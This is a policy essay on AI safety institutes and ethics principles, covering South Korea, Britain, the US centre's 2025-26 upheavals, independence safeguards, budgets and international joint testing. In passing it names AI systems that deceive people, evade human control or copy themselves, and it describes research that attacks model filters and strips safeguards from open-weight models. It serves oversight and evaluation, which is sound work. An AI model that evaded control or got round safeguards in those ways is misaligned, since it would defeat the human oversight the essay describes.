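Brent Mittelstadt, a philosopher at Oxford, made the best-known case against relying on ethics principles alone in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (2019). He noticed that AI ethics was converging on principles much like the four in medical ethics, which are respecting the patient's autonomy, avoiding harm, doing good and acting justly. These principles have influenced medicine, but Mittelstadt argued that they depend on conditions that exist in medicine and not in AI development.

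Doctors and patients broadly share the goal of improving the patient's health, and doctors have a duty to put the patient's interests first. AI developers work for companies and have no such duty to the people their products affect. Medicine also has a long professional history from which young doctors learn good conduct, while AI developers come from many disciplines and share no comparable tradition. Hospitals have had decades to develop ways, such as ethics committees, to apply principles to decisions about particular patients. Doctors who behave badly may be sued or lose the right to practise, but most AI developers don't need a licence to work.

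Mittelstadt also suspected that the agreement on principles was shallower than it looked. Words like "fairness" and "dignity" are vague enough that people with opposed political views can sign the same document, but they disagree again as soon as someone tries to apply it.

Some of this has changed since 2019. Safety institutes have supplied part of the missing method, at least for hacking and a few other dangers, and the EU and South Korea have passed laws with penalties. The duty to put other people's interests first is still missing. An unnamed industry official quoted in The Korea Times' *Korea's AI ethics principles lack binding force, specificity* (2026) described the new principles as "things that we obviously need to do anyway" and expected little practical effect, which is roughly what Mittelstadt would have predicted. If every company can say that it already complies, the principles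 do not require any of them to change.

One reply is that he expected too much. UNESCO presents values as ideals that help shape policy and law, and principles as a more concrete form of those ideals for policymakers to use. The South Korean government calls its own text a starting point for discussion. On this view, principles need only settle which harms are worth measuring and who should have a say. In the hospital example, someone had to think of hospitals, and someone had to decide whether to consult nurses and patients about the threshold or only the developer.

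The reply is more convincing about consultation than about the choice of harms. Between them, UNESCO's ten principles and South Korea's seven could cover almost any harm. When principles conflict, UNESCO calls for an assessment of the particular situation, and the South Korean government states that it deliberately did not rank its principles. This gives an institute with a dozen testers and 40 possible harms little help in deciding which to test first.

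The texts are more definite about who should have a say. Under the South Korean principles, everyone with a stake in AI has a right to take part in discussions about its development and use, and developers should try to guarantee that right. UNESCO names groups that security engineers might well forget, such as people with disabilities and speakers of minority languages. Before an institute proposes a limit on wrong medical answers, for example, it should talk to patients, including some who don't speak the majority language.

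### South Korea's two articles

South Korea's AI Basic Act provides for both kinds of work, in separate chapters. In the version that the Ministry of Science and ICT (2026) lists as amended on 20 January 2026, Article 12, "AI Safety Institute", is in the chapter on the bodies that run national AI policy, and Article 27, "AI Ethics Principles", opens the chapter on ethics and trustworthiness.

Article 12 of South Korea's AI Basic Act puts the AI safety institute under the science ministry and tasks it with analysing risks, developing standards and technologies for safety evaluation, and cooperating with other countries, according to *One Law Sets South Korea’s AI Policy* (2025), a report by the American technology think tank ITIF. The institute opened in November 2024, a month before the National Assembly passed the Act, as the Stimson Center's *South Korea’s AI Basic Act* notes.

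Article 27 lets the government issue ethics principles. According to Shin & Kim, a Korean law firm, these cover safety, reliability and accessibility. ECIPE, a Brussels think tank, lists human life and health, access to products, and AI's contribution to human life and prosperity. Neither summary mentions dignity, although the government made it the first of its three values when it wrote the principles. Dignity does appear in Article 1, which in CSET's English translation, *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), gives the Act's purpose as "to protect human rights and dignity", improve the quality of life and strengthen national competitiveness.

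Neither Article 12 nor Article 27 puts a duty on companies. Article 12 gives the institute its tasks and legal basis. The South Korean government states that the ethics principles under Article 27 have no binding legal force and do not replace any law, and that the attached notes should not be read as creating new duties. Choi Kyoung-jin, who directs an AI policy centre at Gachon University, told The Korea Times that there are "no sanctions for not following" the principles. Their clearest effect is inside government, because ministries are supposed to base their own ethics standards for particular fields on them. Article 40 covers demands for data and inspections, and other articles set out the duties and fines that bind companies.

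The Act therefore doesn't make Article 12 hard law and Article 27 soft law, and it doesn't divide them by subject either. In ITIF's translation, it bases AI ethics on human dignity but gives the aim as a "safe and reliable AI society" that protects people's rights, lives and property. The notes on the safety principle discuss cyberattacks, biological risks, and systems that deceive people, evade human control or copy themselves, all typical subjects for a safety institute. The Korean AI Safety Institute also combines the two subjects, describing its work with partners as an effort to increase "the safety and ethics of AI technology".

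Safety research and ethics guidance differ most clearly in who does the work. The ministry prepared the principles with KISDI, a policy research institute, while the safety institute belongs to an electronics research institute. This is a reasonable division of skills, but the two sides need a link. The notes provide only a weak one, because they list the task of preparing safety standards and testing systems under "government and society", a heading that covers nearly everyone.

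This could soon cause trouble because the government has promised checklists that organisations in each sector can use to assess themselves. If the checklist for medical software includes a question about whether a product is safe enough, and the institute has a test with a pass mark for the same danger, a software company won't know which counts. The science minister, who is responsible for both, could prevent this by having each safety question on a checklist refer to the institute's test where one exists.

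ITIF proposed a more ambitious link in September 2025. It wanted the National Assembly to amend Article 12 so that the institute could test AI systems already in use in "high-impact" sectors, monitor their failures and publish its findings. The Act's list of high-impact uses includes nuclear plants and drinking water, as well as hiring, loan assessments and the grading of schoolchildren. Complaints about AI in hiring or lending are usually about unfairness. An institute with this mandate would therefore spend much of its time measuring ethical harms. This work suits its skills, but it would need more staff to do it without neglecting frontier models.

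### Britain's narrower remit

Britain, by contrast, narrowed the focus of its AI institute when renaming it in February 2025. The institute's 2023 founding paper had included effects on society among the subjects to evaluate. The government now said the institute would concentrate on the most serious risks with security implications, such as the use of AI to help develop chemical and biological weapons, carry out cyberattacks, or commit fraud and child sexual abuse. It would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The institute would also set up a team with the Home Office, the interior ministry, to study the criminal use of AI.

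The technology secretary, Peter Kyle, justified the change by saying that a government's main job is to keep its citizens safe, and that the new focus would protect them from people who want to use AI against them. He also insisted that the institute's work would not change, which is hard to reconcile with an announcement that it was dropping two subjects, though it may have done little on either. The OECD's database of AI policies describes the same event as a broadening of the mandate to include offensive uses of AI, without mentioning the subjects the institute dropped.

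The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies the social effects of AI, objected to the cut. Its associate director, Michael Birtwistle, was concerned that the government had explicitly removed bias from the scope of the government's AI institute. He warned that a range of harms to people and society could go unaddressed. The previous government had promised to deal with them through the AI institute, and he saw no clear plan for anyone else to do so.

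No single body took over these subjects. The Equality and Human Rights Commission enforces the law against discrimination, whether or not a computer made the decision. The data protection regulator covers unfair uses of personal information, including many automated decisions. Ofcom, the communications regulator, supervises online platforms and must consider freedom of expression in doing so. In 2023 the government had asked existing regulators to apply a set of AI principles, including fairness, within their own fields, but it did not put those principles into law.

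This leaves Britain with regulators who can take an offender to court over bias but probably have few people able to test a frontier model. It also has an excellent laboratory for hacking and biological weapons, but no regulator that can act on what the laboratory finds. Birtwistle's objection is therefore strongest on evidence. The law against discrimination did not change in 2025, but a person who suspects that an AI system has treated them unfairly will struggle to prove it from a single refusal. They need a comparison across thousands of cases, which is the sort of evidence the institute knows how to produce.

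The case for dropping freedom of speech is better than the case for dropping bias. Testers can easily measure how often a model refuses to discuss a topic such as immigration, or whether it criticises one party more readily than another. But there is no agreed correct rate, and a laboratory that answers to ministers would be a poor judge of political balance in the chatbots that voters use. Parliament has already decided much of what counts as discrimination, so testers could measure bias against existing law without making political choices.

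Britain could fill the gap without reversing the decision. The institute could show the equality and data protection regulators how to use Inspect, its free evaluation software, and lend them a few testers when a serious complaint comes in. The regulators would choose what to test and decide how to act on the results, and the institute would only help with the measurement. Testers are scarce, but this arrangement would cost far less than building a second laboratory.

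A government that has split the work by subject can check for such gaps by picking one harm and asking the bodies concerned who would handle it. For example, a chatbot on a welfare website might give worse advice in Bengali than in English. If the safety institute refers the case to the equality regulator, and the regulator has the legal power to act but no means of testing chatbots, the government still has to pay someone to run the test.

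## Placing the institute in government and protecting its independence

After settling the institute's tasks, a government has to decide where in the state to put it. That choice determines who can appoint the director, reassign the staff or stop a report. Governments have used at least five legal forms.

| Legal form | Speed | Hiring | Credibility | Protection from political change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
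| Unit inside a ministry (Britain) | Months, with no new law | Civil service rules, which ministers can relax | High inside government | Weak: ministers can change its name, remit or department by announcement |
| Centre inside a standards agency (United States) | Months, with no new law | Federal pay scales, unless Congress makes exceptions | Shares the agency's name for neutral measurement | Some from the agency's habits, almost none from law |
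| Centre inside a public research institute (South Korea) | Months | The research institute's own contracts | High among engineers | Moderate: a statute names it, but the science minister oversees it |
| University-hosted body (Singapore) | Fast if a suitable laboratory exists | University contracts, including students and visitors | High among academics, lower for secret work | Moderate: ministers do not manage the staff but can end the grant |
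| Office inside an enforcing authority (European Union) | Fast to open, years to acquire powers | Slow, under EU staff rules | Companies have to answer it, though perhaps less candidly | Strong for its powers, weaker for its independence from the authority's leaders |

Singapore had the easiest start, because it gave the institute's role to a research centre that Nanyang Technological University had opened in 2022. In 2021, the European Commission proposed the law that gives its AI Office its powers, but it didn't open the office until 2024. A government worried about next year's models can't wait three years, so it should probably start its institute without a new law and add one later.

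Placing the institute in a ministry can slow hiring, but it gives staff access to secret intelligence. A university can take on a foreign doctoral student for the summer, or a professor for one day a week. A ministry may need months to vet either of them, but afterwards they can read intelligence on what a particular hacking group is trying to do. Staff probably need that access if the institute mostly studies cyberattacks and weapons, but not if it mostly studies medical advice in several languages.

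An institute's credibility depends on its audience. People all over the world trust NIST's measurements regardless of which party holds the White House, and an AI centre inside NIST starts with some of that trust. But ministers tend to listen to people they know. A university laboratory would be very unlikely to get a prime minister to read its letter to MPs within a day, as the British directors did.

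The kinds of institute that are quickest to set up are also the easiest to change. British ministers needed no act of Parliament to found their institute, narrow its remit or move it to another department. It has kept its staff and reputation through these changes, so weak legal protection does not always lead to harm, though the American centre has fared worse.

### The American centre from 2023 to 2026

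The Biden administration announced the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023, two days after the president signed a broad executive order on AI. An executive order directs federal agencies without a vote in Congress, and the next president can revoke it. Supporters in Congress saw this risk and tried to give the institute a firmer legal basis. The House Science Committee's *H.R. 9497, AI Advancement and Reliability Act* (2024) lists OpenAI, Anthropic and Google among the bill's backers. The committee approved the bill in September 2024, but it never became law. President Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day in office in January 2025, and the institute's first director left a few weeks later.

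The safety institute founded under Biden survived under Trump as CAISI, with a different purpose. When Commerce Secretary Lutnick renamed it in June 2025, he told it to concentrate on demonstrable risks such as cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, to assess foreign AI systems, and to be industry's main contact in government. It continued to test models, and this work won support in Trump's party. In a letter from his office (2026), Republican Senator Ted Budd praised its public evaluations of models by the Chinese company DeepSeek, published in September 2025 and May 2026, which warned of security weaknesses. He valued them because they helped American businesses avoid unsafe Chinese products.

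According to ABC News, a new director lost the job within days of starting in April 2026, and his successor resigned after a few months. The head of NIST has also been acting director since then. Also around April, Lutnick invited two White House officials to co-manage the centre, Michael Kratsios (who runs the Office of Science and Technology Policy) and Sean Cairncross (the National Cyber Director). Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) repeated this account from the news website The Information, whose source was a senior Commerce Department official.

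On 2 June Trump signed Executive Order 14409, on AI innovation and security. According to Budd's letter, the order directed the Treasury secretary and the heads of the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency to build a classified process for measuring the hacking ability of advanced models. They would also set the threshold at which a model counts as a "covered frontier model", and the NSA's director would decide when to share assessments with developers and researchers. CAISI, which already tested models for hacking ability, was not one of the three agencies.

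A week later The Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports while the administration put the order into effect. Gizmodo's summary of the story, *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, named Cairncross as one of those officials. Some people in the administration thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. The centre could still test models and share the results inside government.

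Trump renamed the centre CAISSI at the end of September. In early October he chose the leaders of a new Super Intelligence Force, with Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, in charge of coordinating federal work on AI. *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026) points out that the force has no statutory authority. On 12 October The Information reported that three senior CAISSI officials were to move to the White House and report to Kratsios and Cairncross. In November two former government officials told the Associated Press (in an article carried by ABC News) that the White House had recently asked the centre's officials to report informally to one of its offices. By then the centre had still not resumed publishing its research.

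Much of this account comes from anonymous sources, and the White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions about the centre. But the October and November reports had different sources and agree on the main point, that staff of a NIST centre now answer, at least in part, to the White House.

### Two readings of the same events

Critics fear that politics will influence the test results. ABC News describes a worry that officials could alter or mute the centre's findings, including those on cybersecurity and biological weapons, to please the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists told the Associated Press that she wanted nonpartisan or bipartisan experts in such institutions. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) argued in June that the administration had gutted agencies and was open to outside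 interests, and that this undermined trust in its oversight of AI. The White House has also intervened in testing by asking companies that autumn to withhold new models from British testers.

The more hopeful view is that the centre was too far from decision-makers. A White House official told The Information that coordination problems with the Commerce Department showed the need to bring its leaders closer. Some observers quoted by ABC News expect the move to raise the centre's profile and perhaps its funding. The argument is plausible, because a team with $10 million a year and no permanent director can easily go unheard when it sits several layers down in a department that also runs the weather service and the census. Britain moved its own institute to the centre of government in the same year, and few people called that a threat to its independence.

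The hopeful view explains the staff moves reasonably well, but it doesn't explain why publication stopped. White House officials can read a report whether or not it is published. There is a security argument for keeping some results secret, because a detailed account of how a model broke into a network could help criminals do the same. That would justify removing the details or delaying a report until developers had fixed the problem, but it is a poor reason to stop publishing reviews altogether, including the kind that warned American companies about DeepSeek.

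ABC News gave no example of an altered result, so the critics' worst fear remains unconfirmed, but outsiders now have no way to check. If the centre found that an American company's newest model was dangerously good at hacking, and someone in the White House asked for a milder conclusion, the public would not know. The hopeful view would be much more convincing if the centre published an unflattering report about an American model.

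### What a statute would change

Congress has been working on a law that would give the centre a firmer basis. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the *AI Security and Innovation Act* (H.R. 9363; U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) with four co-sponsors on 18 June 2026, and the House Science Committee approved it 29 to 0 a week later. The bill's stated purpose is American leadership in the "research, development, and evaluation" of AI systems. The 2024 bill used almost the same phrase but specified evaluation of the systems' "robustness, resilience, and safety", words that the 2026 statement of purpose omits.

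The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026) would require the commerce secretary to set up a Center for AI Security and Innovation (again abbreviated CAISI) inside NIST within 60 days. The centre would measure risks to national and economic security, test American and foreign systems, and make voluntary testing agreements with companies, but it would have no power to regulate. The committee also added three tasks: standards for AI agents, research on explaining how models work, and tracking how far AI is automating AI research.

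Comparing the bill with the events of 2026 shows how much protection it would have given.

A statute would have protected the centre's existence and its place in NIST, because only Congress can repeal one, while a president can quickly revoke an executive order. The statute would also have protected the centre's legal name, although Trump might still have used another one in public, as he did when he started calling the Defense Department the Department of War.

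The text would not have protected the director who lost his job in April. It has the secretary appoint the director but sets no term of office and no conditions for dismissal. It allows three months to appoint the first director but sets no deadline for replacing one who leaves, so the long vacancy could still have happened.

The bill also would not have ensured that reports kept being published. Under a clause headed "Optional publication", the director "may" publish an evaluation. A director who can be dismissed at any time is unlikely to publish one against the White House's wishes. Publications would go through NIST's usual internal review, which would give scientists a formal role in checking them, but only as far as the director finds this practicable.

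The transfer of the three officials is harder to judge. Federal agencies often lend staff to the White House, and the bill doesn't forbid it. But the bill offers another way to solve the coordination problem. The White House would have to include the director whenever it brought agencies together on AI policy, and the director could send assessments directly to the National Security Council. If those rights had been law, the administration would have had less reason to transfer the officials.

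The bill also gives companies some control over what the public learns. The centre could not publish information a company supplied unless the company agreed, and no federal, state or local government could use that information to regulate the related activity. Companies will probably share more on these terms. But it is unclear from the text whether the result of a test on a model lent by a company counts as that company's information, and a cautious lawyer might advise the director to ask permission before publishing it.

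Funding is another weak point. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that Congress provided up to $10 million for 2026 and that the bill would authorise $20 million a year until 2032. An authorisation only sets out what Congress intends to spend, and a separate appropriations law has to provide the money each year. Obernolte called $20 million "insufficient" and proposed $100 million. He also tried to remove a limit of 15 on the technical experts the centre could hire outside normal federal pay rules. He withdrew both amendments because nobody yet knew the right numbers. In *Opening Statement of Chairman Brian Babin at Full Committee Markup*, Babin supported the increases and suggested that even they might be too small, but he did not want to endanger the bill.

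The whole section of law would expire five years after enactment. An expiry date is sensible in a field that changes this fast, because it makes Congress review the centre. But it also means the centre could close in the early 2030s without its opponents having to act.

The bill's prospects this year are poor. Shutt (2026) reported in *Congress returns before midterms, but no action expected on AI* that members would sit only briefly in September before campaigning until mid-November. Saxena (2026) found in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of the 11 had reached the House floor by 17 September. Both chambers would have to pass the bill in the few weeks between the election and the start of the new Congress in January 2027, when unfinished bills lapse and must be reintroduced.

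Obernolte is also seeking to establish the centre through a larger bill, which he drafted with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) includes a section on the centre, and according to Roll Call the draft would also override many state AI laws. A large bill can help a small provision pass Congress, but this one would make the centre depend on the outcome of a fight over states' rights, even though every committee member who voted supported the centre.

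### Safeguards a founder can write in

A statute protects an institute's independence only if it contains the right clauses. Four are worth insisting on, and Britain has already put versions of them into law for the Office for Budget Responsibility, which forecasts the economy and the public finances. Ministers have an interest in optimistic forecasts, much as they might in favourable test results for a model from a company that is about to build a data centre.

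**A fixed term for the director.** A five-year term makes it easier for a director to give a minister bad news early on, but it offers little protection if the minister can still dismiss the director at will. The head of the US Bureau of Labor Statistics had a four-year term, but Trump fired her partway through it in August 2025, after a weak jobs report. The leaders of the British forecasting office are safer, because the finance minister needs the consent of a committee of MPs to appoint or remove them. No director of an institute in the table appears to have comparable protection. American courts have been narrowing Congress's power to protect officials from dismissal, so the founders of an American institute might have to settle for requiring the secretary to explain a dismissal to Congress in writing.

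**A duty to publish.** The forecasting office has to publish at least two forecasts a year, so the public would notice if it missed one. No AI safety institute seems to have a general duty to publish its test results. Britain's institute publishes a lot, but by choice. A workable rule could require a summary of each evaluation within 90 days of a model's release, unless a named minister signs an order to withhold it on security grounds. The institute would report each year how many orders ministers had signed, so dangerous details could stay secret but the public would know how often summaries were withheld. The American bill requires a yearly report to two committees of Congress on the centre's budget, goals and staffing gaps, which is useful but much weaker.

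A separate budget line would help protect the institute, because the head of a larger agency can shrink an institute funded from the agency's own budget without announcing it. The American centre has something close to a separate line, but the wording "up to $10 million" sets a maximum and no minimum. Canada promised its institute a sum for five years, which gives the staff more security than a yearly decision, although a later government could still cut it. South Korea's institute has a firmer legal basis than either, in Article 12 of the AI Basic Act, but the Act as passed in 2024 allows the science minister to run such an institute and does not require it.

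**An outside scientific board.** Independent scientists can check whether the tests support the conclusions, and they can complain in public if someone changes a conclusion for reasons other than the evidence. The clearest example is in the EU's AI Act, which provides for a panel of independent experts who can formally alert the AI Office when they suspect that a general-purpose model poses a specific risk across the union. Britain's taskforce had an advisory board in 2023 that included the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, but ministers created it and could dissolve it. The American bill requires the director to seek the views of small businesses, academics and nonprofit organisations, but lets the director choose whom to ask. A board is of little use if its members depend on AI companies for their income, so the law should make them declare their interests. It should also give them the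 right to publish their own opinion.

The EU's AI Office shows that legal powers do not guarantee independence. It can fine developers, but it is part of the European Commission, whose leaders also negotiate trade with the United States and want European AI companies to succeed. They could ask the office to treat a company leniently without changing the law. The expert panel offers some protection because its members do not work for the Commission.

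A founder who can secure only one of the four protections should probably choose the duty to publish. The other three are easier to get around quietly. A minister can pressure a director who has a fixed term, delay money that has its own budget line, or ignore a board. But anyone can see when a publication date has been missed. If the American centre had had this duty in June 2026, officials could still have stopped its reports, but one of them would have had to sign the order.

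## Paying for staff and computing, and sharing work with other countries

Legal safeguards are of little use to an institute that can't afford testers or the computers they need. Governments have promised their institutes between about $5 million and $80 million a year, and salaries take up most of any plausible budget. A country near the bottom of that range has to decide which work to do itself and which to leave to other countries.

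### Money announced and money spent

Britain has the largest budget. In a plan published in October 2025, the science ministry, DSIT (2025), gave the AI Security Institute (AISI) £66 million for 2025–26 and £60 million a year from 2026–27 to 2029–30. That is about $89 million for the first year and $80 million for each later one, at the exchange rate used in Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* in October 2026 (£120 million to $161 million). The ministry said the money was enough to maintain current operations, and warned that actual spending might differ from its plans.

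The £120 million in that conversion is new money for the institute, which HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced without giving a number of years. It would raise the yearly budget to £100 million if spread over the three financial years from April 2027, but to only £80 million if spread over six. Actual spending is harder to follow because the budget request that DSIT (2026) explained to Parliament in May puts AI in a spending line that also covers broadband and the regulator Ofcom.

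The American centre received $10 million for 2026, the same as in each of the previous two years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Congress directed "no less than" $55 million to AI research at NIST, the centre's parent agency, according to Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations Tech Funding in Commerce Justice and Science Bill*. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, puts the centre's real budget at about $15 million, because a federal technology fund also lent it $10 million spread over 2025 and 2026. The president has asked Congress for $27 million for 2027.

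The table converts these and two smaller budgets to US dollars, at about 70 US cents per Canadian or Australian dollar. Australia's budget is assumed to cover four years. All the figures are plans, requests or ceilings, not actual spending.

| Country | Sum | US dollars a year | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | £60 million a year to 2029–30 | $80 million | Planned, before the extra £120 million |
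| United States | Up to $10 million for 2026 | $10 million | Ceiling set by Congress, before the loan |
| United States | $27 million for 2027 | $27 million | Requested by the president |
| Canada | C$50 million over five years | $7 million | Announced in 2024 |
| Australia | A$29.9 million | $5 million | Announced in 2025 |

South Korea and Japan run their institutes inside larger public bodies, which makes their costs hard to separate, so staff numbers are a better guide. South Korea planned for about 30 people when it opened its institute in 2024. Japan's institute had about the same number in late 2025, when the government said it wanted to double it. Britain's has more than 100 technical staff, according to the annual report that DSIT (2026) published in July.

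These comparisons make the American budget look strange, since most of the companies whose models need testing are in the United States. The Institute for Progress calculates that the American centre would receive $850 million a year if the United States spent the same share of its total budget on it as Britain spends on its own. The think tank doesn't recommend that much. It estimates that $84 million would pay for everything the administration has asked of the centre, while $26 million would cover basic tests and standards but leave little capacity to work with industry or other countries. These estimates may be high because the think tank is arguing for more money, but Obernolte proposed even more, $100 million.

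### Hiring people whom companies pay more

An AI company may pay an experienced researcher several times what a ministry can. The top of the ordinary federal pay scale in Washington was $195,200 in 2025, and the Institute for Progress expects the American centre to need special pay authorities to offer senior researchers more. Britain adds a "technical talent allowance" to the normal civil service salary. In 2025 AISI advertised its most senior research posts at about £145,000, of which slightly more than half was the allowance. According to AISI's *Careers*, the government also pays 28.97% of base salary, excluding the allowance, into the employee's pension. For these posts, that is about £20,000 a year.

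Pay is only part of the difficulty, because companies also hire faster. The Civil Service Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026) notes that leading AI specialists expect to start work about a week after applying. The British civil service normally hires through fair and open competition, which the Commission regulates and which usually takes much longer. However, the law lets the Commission exempt an appointment if the needs of the civil service justify it.

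In 2024 AISI asked for help, and the Commission tried a new kind of exemption called a "class approval". The institute could hire a small number of people for specified kinds of post without asking permission for each person, as long as it put them through technical and behavioural interviews. The Commission monitored the results and then allowed more appointments. Such exemptions give departments specialist skills for a fixed period, not permanent staff. They also carry a risk of favouritism, and the Commission publishes the ones it approves for senior posts. It has since offered the same arrangement to other organisations, so a founder in another country could reasonably copy it.

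AISI can also recruit technical staff of almost any nationality and sponsor their visas, though its other staff must meet the usual civil service nationality rules. Security vetting limits the benefit, because common levels of clearance usually require at least two years' recent residence in Britain, and the highest requires ten. A newly arrived hacking expert may therefore be able to build a test immediately but have to wait years to read the intelligence that would make it realistic.

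Secondments and short terms bring in people who would never make a career in government. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told Congress in July 2026 that the American centre should recruit people for "tours of duty". Agencies can also lend staff to the centre, and universities can send academics for a few years. Someone who recently left a company knows how its engineers currently work, which a permanent official can't learn from published papers. But a tester who hopes to return to that company has a reason to test its models leniently. An institute can reduce this problem by keeping such people off their previous employer's models and requiring them to declare any job talks. It should also stagger the terms so that a whole team doesn't leave at once.

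Another proposal in Congress, the EPIC Act, would create a charitable foundation that could take money from companies and philanthropists to support NIST, including through fellowships at the centre. The foundation could pay people quickly and flexibly. It would also let AI companies fund the people who test them, so its rules on donors would matter more than its size.

It is harder to tell how long people stay. AISI does not appear to publish a turnover rate, and its growth past 100 technical staff shows only that more people arrived than left. Its leaders have changed quickly. In mid-2026 AISI listed Adam Beaumont, formerly of the intelligence agency GCHQ, as interim director, Geoffrey Irving as chief scientist and Jade Leung as chief technology officer. In September Leung became vice-chair, as the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026)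 announced, and also became security adviser to the government's AI taskforce. By the end of November the institute had new directors, and its careers page described Irving as the former chief scientist. The institute kept publishing tests throughout, so it has probably learned to work with frequent departures. A smaller institute might not manage this, since only one person there may understand a particular test.

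### What the computing is for

Testing a finished model takes far less computing than training one. The amount of computing in each case depends on the number of tokens, the fragments of words that a model reads and writes. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six calculations per token for each of the model's parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and running the finished model takes about two. If a company trains a model on 30 trillion tokens and an institute uses 10 billion to test it, the test takes (2 × 10 billion) ÷ (6 × 30 trillion), or about one nine-thousandth, of the computing used for training.

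The cost of a test still varies enormously. A model that answers 2,000 questions with 1,000 tokens each uses 2 million tokens, which would cost $16 at an assumed price of $8 per million. In a hacking test, an agent might make ten attempts at each of 40 tasks and use 25 million tokens per attempt as it explores a network, writes programs and corrects its mistakes. That adds up to the 10 billion tokens in the example, which would cost $80,000.

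Spending less on such tests can make a model look safer than it is. AISI has warned that people should always consider the computing budget when interpreting a model's estimated cyber risk, according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns*. A poorly funded institute should therefore publish its spending per attempt next to the result.

Research on safeguards needs a different kind of computing. Researchers may run another model for days to generate thousands of attacks that test a company's filters. They have to retrain an open-weight model to find out whether someone could remove its safeguards, and this requires control of the chips it runs on. An institute can rent these chips, but it needs some of them all year because research has no natural end date.

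Companies may offer to cover part of the cost. Britain's planned AI Biosecurity Lab, which is separate from AISI, will receive £100 million from the government and up to £200 million in credits to use AI models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Credits are useful for work such as detecting outbreaks, but depending on them is risky for an institute that judges those companies' models. Such an institute should at least pay for its basic tests from its own budget.

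### A budget for 40 technical staff

The example below is for a mid-sized country whose institute has 40 technical staff. Each year they run eight full tests of frontier models, including long hacking tasks, and 24 short tests of systems in the country's languages and public services. The ratios for staff and overheads come from the Institute for Progress, which based its support ratio on organisations such as AISI. The remaining figures are assumptions.

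| Item | Calculation | Yearly cost | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical staff | 40 × $200,000 | $8.0 million | Assumed average salary of $110,000, times the think tank's 1.8 for the full cost of a post |
| Support staff | 5 × $200,000 | $1.0 million | One for every eight technical staff, within the think tank's range; same cost assumed |
| Other overheads | 10% of staff costs | $0.9 million | Think tank's ratio |
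| Outside contracts | 10% of the $9.9 million above | $1.0 million | Think tank's ratio |
| Computing for full tests | 8 tests × 400 attempts × $200 | $0.64 million | Assumed |
| Computing for short tests | 24 tests × $5,000 | $0.12 million | Assumed |
| Rented chips for research | 24 chips × 8,760 hours × $2.50 | $0.53 million | Assumed |
| Total | | $12.2 million | |

Staff account for about three quarters of the total cost. At the think tank's US figure of $350,000 per post, the same institute would cost about $20 million, twice what Congress allows the US centre.

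The $200 per attempt is the least certain figure. If models need ten times as much computing to show their full hacking ability, the eight full tests will cost $6.4 million instead of $0.64 million, and the total will rise to about $18 million. The Institute for Progress expects staff costs to fall, because engineers can move to other work once they have built a set of tests that lasts for years. That seems optimistic for hacking tests, because at the current rate of progress a test that is hard today may be too easy by next year.

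Halving the budget to $6.1 million would cut some of the work by more than half. Suppose the full budget supports 16 people on full tests in two teams, eight on short tests, eight on safeguard research, four on software, and four on standards and incident reports. The smaller budget pays for 20 technical staff and two support staff. The institute might keep one team of eight for full tests, six people for short tests, and two each for research, software and standards. It could do four full tests and 18 short ones a year, and rent eight chips instead of 24.

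The smaller institute would lose the four full tests and three quarters of its safeguard research. It would have no second team when two companies release models in the same fortnight, and if one of the two software engineers resigned just before a test, the other might not be able to repair the test alone. The first signs of these problems would be late reports and postponed research.

A better cut for a country without a frontier developer would be to drop full tests and use other institutes' results. Eight people could then continue with short tests, six with safeguard research, and six with software, standards and incidents, including checking foreign results. This works only if other countries share enough of what they find.

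### The international network

Governments set up a network of institutes partly to share work. Ten countries and the EU agreed to cooperate on the science of AI safety at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and the International Network of AI Safety Institutes held its first meeting in San Francisco that November. Its first members were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. Kenya joined without an institute, and Australia didn't announce one until a year later. Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that Britain often helped other countries set up their institutes.

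The members began by testing the same model separately to see whether they got the same results. For the San Francisco meeting, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta, on general knowledge, several languages and its tendency to make things up. They found that small differences in method could change the results. A laboratory that words the instructions slightly differently, for example, may report a different score for the same model. A country that wants to use another's results therefore needs to know the exact test settings as well as the score.

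In a second exercise, led by Singapore in early 2025, members tested two open-weight models in ten languages, including Cantonese, Farsi, Kiswahili, Malay and Telugu. They translated more than 6,000 requests covering privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property, and attempts to get around the safeguards. The safeguards varied by language and type of harm, and were generally somewhat weaker outside English. The members also compared human judgements of the answers with those of another AI model, and found that the model was more reliable in some languages than in others. An institute that relied on automatic marking could therefore miss failures in the languages where the safeguards were weakest.

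In July 2025 the members began testing agents. Singapore led tests of whether agents leak sensitive information or assist with fraud, while Britain led tests of hacking. The participants concentrated on problems with testing methods and did not try to rank the models. This was sensible because laboratories can differ in many more ways when they run a multi-step task than when they ask a single question. For example, one laboratory might stop an agent after 50 steps and another after 200.

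In December 2025 the network renamed itself the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain took over as coordinator. The Australian blog hey.paris suggests that the members dropped "safety" to keep the Americans involved. This is plausible, since the American institute had dropped the word from its own name six months earlier. The new name also fits the joint exercises, which have done more to improve measurement than to establish which models are safe. Agreeing on methods remains the network's most useful work, because it can continue when governments disagree about regulation.

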